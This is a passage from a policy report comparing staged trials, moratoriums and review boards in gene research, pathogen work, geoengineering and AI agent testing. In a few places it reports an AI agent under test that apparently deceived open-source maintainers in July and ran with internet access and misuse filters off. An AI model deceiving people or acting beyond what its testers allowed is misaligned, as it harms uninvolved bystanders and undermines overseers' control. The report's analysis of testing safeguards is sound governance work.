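#### Going up in steps

One remedy is to start small and use each result to decide on the next step. Keith and colleagues describe a cloud-brightening programme that would begin by testing sprayers over land under clear skies, then treat clouds near the coast, and then move out to sea. Before the cloud tests, the team would use a model to predict how the clouds would change, and the experiment would count as a failure if the prediction was too inaccurate. This is a good rule because researchers must show that they understand a small effect before they cause a larger one.

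Proceeding in steps works best when researchers control the size of the effect. Virologists have no equivalent of a very small release, because one infected worker could be enough to start an outbreak. The growth limit in EcoHealth's grant was a kind of step, but it could stop the work only after somebody had made the virus. AI testers can widen an agent's access gradually, from a simulation to a few real services whose owners have agreed, but they have less control over how much more capable the next model will be. In geoengineering, Hamilton fears a series of successful steps because each one makes the next easier to justify.

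#### Approvals that expire

Another remedy is to make permission lapse when the thing being tested changes. AISI's approval of open internet access did not lapse in this way. Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as a first signal, then comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This comparison is meant to identify models that need closer assessment, but testers could also use it to decide when an approval has expired. If AISI had tied its approval to an older model's scores in closed tests, it would have had to decide again for a clearly better model.

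The decision might still have been wrong. A hacking score does not measure willingness to deceive people, and before July AISI had no strong reason to think it needed to measure that. Automatic review would have given AISI the modest benefit of making sure someone asked the question again.

#### Proxies fixed beforehand

A regulator can also base the threshold on something easier to observe instead of estimating the real danger. The tools that the United States and the World Health Organization use to assess the pandemic risk of animal flu viruses already include spread between ferrets as a factor, according to Belser, Barclay and colleagues in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*. A rule could require outside review of every plan to make a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, whatever the researchers think the virus would do in people.

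Fixing the proxy beforehand also prevents people from reinterpreting it later. In 2011 Fouchier told a reporter that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he argued that the virus was adapted to ferrets and would probably not spread efficiently among people. He may have had good scientific reasons, but under a fixed rule the review would not have depended on them. The drawback is that a crude proxy catches harmless work, as the 2014 pause did.

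For AI tests, the most useful proxies may be features of the set-up more than of the model. Before a run starts, a tester can check whether the agent can reach the internet, whether the misuse filters are off, and whether a person or a program can stop it. A rule requiring outside review for any test with open internet access and no filters would have covered AISI's test in July. It would have covered the Irregular tests only if someone had tested the internet connection beforehand.

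## What do moratoriums and bans on experiments achieve?

With a review threshold, somebody must still judge each experiment. A moratorium or ban avoids this by stopping a whole class of work at once. Supporters of moratoriums often cite one that biologists imposed on themselves in 1974.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. They called the product recombinant DNA. After one team put frog genes into bacteria, other scientists worried that somebody would do the same with genes for cancer or drug resistance and that the bacteria would escape.

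In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group decided to ask researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments it thought most dangerous until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The request appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

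The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, about seven months after the letter appeared. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that the most hazardous experiments should wait. Their recommendations led to NIH's 1976 guidelines, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The guidelines were binding on researchers who took NIH money but voluntary for companies.

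Admirers credit the scientists with stopping before anyone was known to have been hurt, and with showing the public that they could govern themselves. The meeting was "contentious and grueling", according to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, and some scientists came to think the exercise was unnecessary. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but later called the moratorium a mistake. Other critics thought the discussion was too narrow, because the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and nearly everyone with a say was a scientist who wanted to use the technique. The experiment that alarmed biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

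Nobody can show that the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments prevented an accident. The technique proved safer than its inventors had feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium is better evidence that scientists can stop briefly, write rules and start again. It helped that few laboratories could do the work, that leaders of the field had asked for the pause, and that the pause was tied to a conference, so everyone could see when that condition had been met.

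### The 2010 biodiversity decision

The best-known international measure on geoengineering comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. In 2010 its members agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and governments had properly considered the risks and the social, economic and cultural effects. The text is on the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*.

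The members made an exception for small-scale scientific studies, which must meet four conditions:

- they take place "in a controlled setting"
- they respect countries' duty not to damage the environment beyond their borders
- researchers need them to collect specific data
- somebody has thoroughly assessed the possible environmental effects beforehand.

The members did not define "controlled setting". A laboratory clearly qualifies, but people can argue about whether a balloon in the stratosphere does. The definition of geoengineering is also unclear. It covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or remove carbon "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity", which could refer to the particular trial or to the eventual use of the technology. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes the decision as discouraging large-scale geoengineering,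 a reading that would exclude most of the trials proposed so far. The ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, thinks that several countries sponsoring or allowing experiments may be violating the decision.

The decision has little legal force. The members only "invited" governments to consider the guidance. They set no penalty and named nobody to decide when the science had become adequate. In 2013 and 2015 they asked governments to report what they had done in response, and Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia answered. In a 2016 decision, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the members noted that "very few Parties" had replied.

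In 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity used stronger language. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) reports that they reaffirmed their 2010 decision at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, and urged members to implement it. Pacific island countries, led by Fiji, also proposed a paragraph expressing deep concern about the growth of "uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments", but by ETC Group's account, Saudi Arabia alone blocked it. The members reaffirmed the decision again in a passage about coral bleaching, which the group considers a warning against cloud brightening on reefs. Australia belongs to the convention, but the Great Barrier Reef project has continued.

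Campaigners still cite the decision. In a briefing for the November 2026 climate talks, the HOME Alliance (2026) called it a "de facto moratorium" and asked governments to uphold it. The alliance also asked them to avoid vague phrases such as "Ocean Climate Solutions", which it fears could open loopholes. A government may find the decision embarrassing to ignore, but it seems to have little practical influence on researchers. When Matt Watson cancelled the SPICE balloon test in 2012, one of his reasons was that no international agreement governed such work, although the members had adopted this decision 19 months earlier.

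### The London Protocol amendment

In 2008 the countries in the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, resolved not to allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research. Ocean fertilisation means adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2010 the countries agreed on a method for deciding what counts as research. Despite these resolutions, which were not legally binding, a private venture put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada in 2012.

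The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol was meant to give such rules legal force. Its operative article forbids only the techniques named in an annex. Members can add to the annex but have so far named only ocean fertilisation, for which a country could still issue a research permit. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a summary from the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, describes the amendment more broadly, as a ban on all marine geoengineering apart from listed research. In 2023 members asked for four more techniques, including marine cloud brightening, to be limited to legitimate research for the time being, according to a statement published by IMO.

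Two-thirds of the Protocol's members must accept the amendment for it to take effect. Britain was the first to do so, in 2016. The amendment was still not in force at the members' meeting in late 2025, where countries were reminded of the importance of accepting it, according to IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). They also drew up a plan to increase ratifications. There is no sign that the amendment has taken effect since, so the 2008 and 2010 resolutions still apply.

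### A non-use agreement and a European moratorium

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other academics launched a campaign for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international bodies. Unlike the 2010 decision, the agreement would make no exception for small outdoor trials, though climate modelling could continue. It would also have no built-in end, because the campaigners think no global institution could control the technology fairly.

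The African environment ministers' call in 2023 gave the idea its strongest political support. But governments have struggled to agree even on studying the subject. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) counts two resolutions on solar geoengineering proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, both mainly to set up expert assessments. Neither was adopted.

In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming. They also wanted the EU to seek international rules against deployment. Under their proposal, research could continue under strong ethical and scientific standards, and the EU would reassess the evidence every five to ten years.

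This advice separates deployment from research more clearly than the 2010 decision does. It would not satisfy people who think research leads to deployment, but regular reviews would at least require someone to decide whether the moratorium was still justified. The advice does not bind the Commission. In November 2026 Lazard still said that governance was lagging behind and that European regulatory frameworks had yet to be developed.

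### Bans in American states

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024. It forbids releasing chemicals, substances or apparatus into the air in the state "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight" (quoted by SRM360). Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* shows that Florida's law uses similar language. Violating Florida's law is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Florida also repealed its licensing system for weather modification and ordered public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might carry equipment for it.

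No other state had enacted a ban by July 2026, but many had considered one. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, including bills against cloud seeding, an older technique for producing rain or reducing hail. *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (SRM360, 2026) lists proposals in 37 states and the federal government.

#### How much do the bans rest on chemtrails?

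About a tenth of Americans believe in "chemtrails", according to Hester and Segall. This false theory holds that the white trails behind aircraft, which are ordinary condensation, contain chemicals sprayed on purpose. The sponsors of Tennessee's bill privately said they were trying to stop chemtrails, State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead?* reported. Supporters cited a White House report on solar geoengineering as evidence, although the report stressed that no comprehensive research programme was planned. Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* points out that the law itself claims "it is documented" that the federal government may conduct experiments by dispersing chemicals.

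The Florida bill's sponsor, Ileana Garcia, made the more reasonable argument that a lot of unauthorised activity was unregulated at both federal and state level (EHN's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*). "A lot" is an exaggeration, but the Make Sunsets launches partly support her claim. Federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but NOAA has no power to stop them. In February 2026 GAO estimated that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error, and found that the forms were not designed for solar geoengineering. Lawmakers who believed in chemtrails had therefore found a real gap in the law, although the secret spraying they wanted to stop did not exist.

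#### What the laws would catch

The bans do not affect condensation trails, because airlines do not produce them to change the weather. They clearly cover a company that releases gas and sells the cooling. It is less clear whether they cover a small scientific trial like SCoPEx, whose researchers wanted to measure how particles behaved, not to change the temperature. A prosecutor could argue that changing the temperature was the ultimate purpose. Parson and Keith foresaw this difficulty with regulating experiments by their purpose.

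Hester and Segall warn that some bills could apply even to a researcher running a climate model. That may be true of badly drafted proposals, but the laws in Tennessee and Florida concern releases into the air, so they would not cover modelling. Their concern about cloud seeding is stronger, because five states that have proposed or enacted bans, including Texas and Utah, also have active cloud-seeding programmes.

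Florida's ban had no documented violations by the summer of 2026, but that doesn't show the ban worked, because there was probably nothing to deter. According to Hester and Segall, the banned activity had never taken place in Florida, and nobody had applied for a weather-modification licence in 68 years.

### How the measures compare

The non-use agreement and the European moratorium are still proposals. The table compares the measures governments or researchers have adopted, along with the earlier pauses in pathogen research and AI testing.

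| Measure | Who is bound | What is exempt | What ends it | Did work move elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody legally, but scientists complied | DNA work thought less dangerous | An international conference | No known cases |
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | Nobody legally | Small, controlled studies | Adequate science and proper consideration of risks | Unclear; some members host trials |
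| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Countries that accept it, once in force | Research with a permit | No built-in end | Too early to tell |
| US state bans, 2024–25 | Anyone in the state | Indoor research and releases for other purposes | Repeal | No known cases |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Researchers who volunteered | Other flu research | 60 days, then rules in some countries | No known cases |
| US pathogen funding pause, 2014 | Mainly recipients of new federal money | Projects granted an exception | A new federal policy | Unclear |
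| AISI pause, 2026 | AISI | Its lower-risk tests | Three safety changes | Developers ran their own tests |

### Do moratoriums buy time for rules?

Supporters argue that a moratorium lets people write rules before an activity becomes too common or profitable to control. The recombinant DNA moratorium fits this argument well. The 2014 pause in pathogen funding and AISI's 2026 pause also led to new rules, though the pathogen policy came late and had gaps.

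The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity has given governments 16 years to build a global system for controlling geoengineering, but they have not built one. In 2012 the convention's members acknowledged that they did not agree on which body should run it. The London Protocol's members adopted an amendment containing rules in 2013, but too few of them have accepted it for it to take effect.

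One reason for the difference is that geneticists, virologists and AI testers wanted to return to work and could not until the rules or repairs were complete. Geoengineering researchers are few, and the 2010 decision does not firmly stop them, so governments feel little pressure from them. Many of the decision's strongest defenders also do not want rules that would allow trials to grow, so they see a permanent moratorium as a success.

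It also matters whether people can agree that the condition for ending a moratorium has been met. Anyone could tell whether the Asilomar conference had met, but people can disagree indefinitely about whether the science of geoengineering is "adequate", especially when some of the missing evidence would have to come from the larger outdoor trials that the decision discourages. The US prohibition of 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research has no built-in end, so it avoids this problem, but it was not meant to buy time.

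### Do they drive work to places with less oversight?

Opponents of moratoriums argue that researchers will move elsewhere. The clearest example is Make Sunsets, whose founder released two balloons in Mexico in 2022. When the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023, the company began launching from Nevada. American regulators did not ask the company about its activities until two years later.

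One two-person company is weak evidence for a general rule. The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that research does not always move elsewhere, even when compliance is voluntary and the technique is valuable. Scientists who ignored the request would have risked losing the skilled colleagues they needed and the journals that would publish their results. NIH awarded the grant for the bat virus experiments in Wuhan several months before the 2014 pause began, although people sometimes describe them as research that the pause drove abroad.

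The argument is stronger where private investors or governments can pay for secret work. Stardust does not need a research council to approve its work or a journal to publish it, and Lazard describes states and companies that increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. A moratorium among cautious countries would not stop them. But neither the 2010 decision nor the state bans appear to have led to Stardust's founding, since its investors had their own reasons to expect a profit. Talati suspects that public opposition to open trials has made private work more attractive, but that opposition would exist without a moratorium.

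Hester and Segall want states to replace bans with permits, partly because a state that forbids all releases cannot demand monitoring or reports from the people who make them. Their model law would make large releases without a permit illegal but allow legitimate research under public supervision. Florida had a lawful route for researchers until it repealed its licensing system, but nobody had used it, and a company like Make Sunsets might not apply for a state permit either.

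## Do independent boards and public consultation improve the decision?

A moratorium stops an experiment but does not settle who should decide what happens next. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research and asked a group of residents for a recommendation.

### The Cambridge review board

Early that year Harvard University wanted to turn part of a biology building into a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second highest of four containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, and that few people came. But several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. In June a Boston weekly ran a cover story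 called "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, called public hearings.

The hearings took two long nights. Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which nobody could do. NIH had just released its guidelines for the research, but Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed out that the people doing the experiments had largely written them. He compared this to letting the tobacco industry write the rules on tobacco safety, as Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) recounts.

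Vellucci proposed a two-year ban. The council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, though Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

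#### Choosing and teaching the board

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a City of Cambridge letter of August 1976. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and it would be hard to find any who had not already made up their minds.

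He picked residents from different parts of the city, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members. One was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but none had done biological research. Not all of them were neutral. Scheffler lists the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky as a member, and he sympathised with Science for the People, a left-wing group that had helped to start the controversy.

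The board could only advise, but it could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans, request reports from the universities' safety committees and take questions from the public. The city gave members the NIH guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. They then met twice a week for more than four months and ran the proceedings like a jury, hearing 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberating for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’*.

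#### The decision

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. P3 experiments would have to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Laboratories would monitor their workers' health and check whether altered organisms were surviving or escaping. A new city committee would oversee the universities' safety committees.

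Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the weakened-strain rule was strict enough for P4 experiments, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council, including Vellucci, voted unanimously to turn nearly all the recommendations into law. The law banned all P4 work.

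The city's law also applied to everyone in Cambridge, whereas the NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. A group of residents had closed a gap that still exists in US policy on pathogen research 50 years later.

#### What followed

Some scientists resented the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, feared delays and took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British laboratory for biological warfare research. Harvard never used its new laboratory for recombinant DNA. By the time it was ready, NIH had relaxed its guidelines so much that the university no longer needed the laboratory and turned the space into offices.

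The city accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules in a 1978 ordinance, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost so many members that it could not legally act. The biotechnology company Biogen discovered the repeal when it wanted to open a laboratory in 1980, and helped to revive the rules. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for its permit every year after spending millions of dollars on a building.

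Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, and the city considered banning the research. The company met more opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance unexpectedly made Cambridge good for business. The ordinance probably helped, since companies knew what the rules were, but Biogen's scientists also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT.

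About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in the city, and there is no known public health crisis caused by recombinant DNA research there or anywhere else, according to Cambridge Day (2026). This suggests the board was right to let the work go ahead, but the NIH guidelines might have been enough without the extra conditions.

The city committee has lasted much longer than the review board. Companies must tell it which genes they will alter and in what organisms, provide floor plans, and let it inspect the laboratory. They need an amended permit to move to a higher containment level. *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2003) contrasts this with Boston, which had an almost identical ordinance but let its committee lapse. When Boston University planned a biodefence laboratory, it withheld details and largely set the terms of the debate. Lipson helps to run the Cambridge system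 and naturally thinks well of it, but the comparison shows that an ordinance achieves little if nobody enforces it.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

NIH's own board, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), had drafted the guidelines that Cambridge adopted. NIH set up the committee in 1974, and NIH's director proposed that a third of its members be non-scientists, such as ethicists and theologians. The committee had to announce its meetings in advance, let the public take part and provide detailed transcripts, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014).

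NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. Scientists developed the weakened *E. coli*, and at Fort Detrick, a high-security government laboratory, they ran some of the experiments people had feared, with reassuring results. NIH then exempted some kinds of experiment and left more decisions to committees at the researchers' own institutions. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe by 1982 and the RAC was running out of things to do.

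#### Genes in people

The RAC took on the new task of reviewing gene transfer, the insertion of genes into human patients. In 1985, well before anyone had submitted a proposal, a subcommittee led by an ethicist issued more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The RAC then reviewed every proposal from institutions that received NIH money for such research, and NIH's director gave formal approval based on the committee's decision.

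The first proposal reached a vote in 1988, and the committee split. The director wanted unanimity, which one of the researchers calls strange in a memoir, *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. The team supplied more data and won a second vote by 13 to 0, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued over what he considered an inadequate review, and the lawsuit delayed the first patient's treatment by several more months, until May 1989. The researchers were partly responsible for the committee's slowness. The Institute of Medicine found that they had been reluctant to hand over safety data because they feared journals would then refuse to publish it.

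Some researchers avoided the committee altogether. One American attempted the first gene transfer abroad, in Italy and Israel, to escape its oversight. The attempt failed, and after it came to light in 1980 he was barred from NIH funding.

#### From approval to closure

In the early 1990s proposals multiplied. Many were similar, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was also reviewing them. NIH and the FDA agreed in 1995 that the RAC would examine only novel proposals. The next year NIH proposed abolishing the committee. After public objections, NIH kept the RAC but removed the committee's role in approving experiments.

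In 1999 a patient named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial. Investigators found conflicts of interest among the researchers and failures in reporting serious side effects. NIH responded partly by having its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee review trials before local ethics and safety boards did, so that these boards could use the committee's advice.

Concern faded again as the research matured. After NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016, only about 1% of proposals needed RAC review (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). NIH stopped the reviews in 2019 and replaced the RAC with a panel that discussed new biotechnologies in general. That panel held its last meeting in September 2025, after the government decided to close it. NIH's director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but didn't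 make clear what they were.

The RAC's history is a good example of rules that tightened and loosened as the evidence changed. But its closure ended the only public reviews of individual gene transfer experiments. The FDA and the local boards meet in private, and the FDA has no authority to consider objections based on values.

### What the public said about SPICE

In 2011 the funders of SPICE asked for evidence of what the public would think of its balloon test after hearing the arguments, to help decide whether the test could pass its stage gate. *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) describes workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham.

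A recruitment agency looked for a mix of ages, backgrounds and levels of education. It told people only that they would discuss society's responses to climate change, so nobody signed up because of strong feelings about geoengineering. Each group met for a day and a half and discussed climate change first, then geoengineering in general, then four specific techniques. Participants learned about SPICE on the second day, when a member of its team came to answer questions.

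The researchers avoided presenting geoengineering as natural, because they suspected that the organisers of an earlier public dialogue had swayed people by doing so. They also avoided calling it an emergency measure, which would have made it harder to object.

In *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) report that almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols. Questions about the test often turned into questions about full-scale use.

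The sample was small, and the researchers belonged to another geoengineering project with the same funders, although that project did no outdoor work. Still, the result is very different from the letter in which 50 organisations demanded the test's cancellation. It also differs from UKRI's later dialogue, in which many participants urged caution about outdoor research. One possible reason is that the SPICE groups were judging a particular test with water, while UKRI's participants were considering a whole field.

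### How the boards compare

The table includes the main boards from all three fields, along with the two American ones described above.

| Board | Who appoints it | Advisory or binding | What it may see | Are its reasons published? | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge review board | City manager | Advisory | Laboratory plans, safety reports, witnesses | Yes | After Harvard planned the laboratory |
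| RAC, until 1996 | NIH director | Binding in practice | Full proposals | Yes, in transcripts | Before each gene transfer trial |
| SPICE panel | Research councils | Advisory | The team's evidence | Unclear | After the design, before the money |
| SCoPEx committee | Harvard | Advisory, but researchers promised to comply | Plans, donors, patents | Yes, but it reached no verdict | After the design |
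| ARIA committee | ARIA | Can refuse once, then advisory | Plans, risks, local engagement | Yes, but late if ARIA refuses | Before outdoor work |
| P3CO committee | HHS | Advisory | Only proposals that funders refer | A description, if funded | After scientific review |
| US pathogen board, 2026 | Federal funding agencies | Apparently advisory | Referred proposals and some audits | In an annual report, with omissions | Before funding |
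| Zurich ethics committee | University | Advisory | The original study plan | Only after complaints | Before the experiment |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | No power | Records from dates OpenAI chose | Yes, with redactions | After the break-in |

### Does consultation only give opponents a veto?

People who have time to learn about an experiment, and no fixed position on it, often approve it. In Cambridge, opponents came closest to winning when councillors voted right after two nights of shouting. The residents on the review board spent about 100 hours on the same subject and let the research continue. Most of the SPICE participants were willing to let the research go ahead after a day and a half. In the Canadian Arctic, ARIA's researchers asked two communities that could have refused, and both agreed.

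The complaint is fairer when researchers consult organisations that have already made up their minds, as the Saami Council had about SCoPEx. Delay can also have the effect of a veto. The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, but it had an end date and a board that had to produce an answer. The discussion that SPICE's funders wanted had no timetable, and the test was cancelled even though the public workshops had gone well.

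The Cambridge board also had an easier question, because it set aside what it called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering and considered only public health. A board with the same limits would probably have approved the SPICE test quickly, without satisfying anyone who objected to the test's purpose.

### Do advisory boards lend legitimacy without control?

Researchers claimed the Zurich ethics committee's approval without following all its advice. The SCoPEx committee had more influence, but Talati, who co-chaired it, says not all of its guidance was used.

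Other advisory boards have had real control because they reported to a council or funder that could stop the work and was prepared to act on their advice. The Cambridge council adopted nearly everything its board recommended, and NIAID did not fund the work on enhanced pathogens that the P3CO committee found unacceptable in 2024. The Zurich committee, by contrast, advised the researchers themselves.

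A promise to publish the advice, like ARIA's, also makes that advice harder to ignore. But an advisory board depends on the goodwill of the body it advises. NIH was able to narrow the RAC's role, end its reviews and replace it without asking Congress. The federal government later closed the RAC's successor.

### Do expert boards share the interests of those they review?

King's tobacco comparison was unfair to the scientists who had stopped their own experiments in 1974, but he was right that they wanted to start again. The Cambridge board thought its members had an advantage here. Its report said they never had to worry that universities would lose money or that researchers would leave.

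Experts do not always protect each other, though. Harvard biologists warned about Harvard's laboratory, and the RAC made a research team produce safety data that it would have preferred to withhold. The more serious problem is who controls what the board sees. The P3CO committee, for example, depended on NIAID to refer projects to it.

Local people can also acquire interests. In 1980 Sullivan told the revived Cambridge committee that its job was "not to obstruct" the biotechnology industry. The Genetics Institute's chief executive later recalled that Vellucci, who wanted the jobs and taxes, had privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing and then let the company in.

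A lay board also relies on experts to tell it what to worry about. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had better data and a more polished case. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with Gilbert at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that nearly everyone had focused on accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The best safeguard is probably a mixed board whose members do not depend on the research for money, with a budget to hire its own specialists and the right to choose which projects it examines.

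### Who speaks for people who are far away or unknown?

Cambridge residents were judging a danger that could have spread well beyond their city. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee asked why anyone should "talk just about Cambridge" when an escaped organism might affect the whole world. Nobody consulted people elsewhere, but Cambridge residents were reasonable substitutes for them because they would probably have caught any infection first.

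Neighbours are good people to consult about a virus laboratory, but they should not be the only ones, because they can protect themselves by sending the danger elsewhere. Cambridge did this when it banned P4 experiments within the city. A national board with public members should also review the work, and other governments should at least hear about the riskiest projects before they begin.

The main dispute in solar geoengineering is about later use, not the local release, so a trial's neighbours are poor substitutes for everyone whom that use would affect. Neighbours should decide whether researchers may use their land, but not whether the research should lead to larger trials. Funders could pay for workshops on that second question in a dozen hot, poor countries, modelled on those held for SPICE, and publish the results before approving outdoor work. The groups might well disagree, and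 Talati points out that no international body is able and willing to govern the research. For now, the results could only inform funders and governments.

Testers of AI agents cannot name every bystander, but they can predict which groups an agent might bother: volunteers who maintain open-source software, forum moderators, owners of small websites, and companies that host other people's code. A panel drawn from these groups could tell testers what contact from an agent is tolerable, how quickly to warn people, and what compensation to offer.

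The panel could not consent for anyone else, so testers would still need permission from the owners of the systems they use. If a test cannot be confined to those systems, an outside board should have to agree beforehand that the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Testers should also publish an address where people can report a suspicious agent and reach someone able to stop it. The maintainers whom Mythos 5 deceived in July had no obvious way of knowing that a government institute was running the test.
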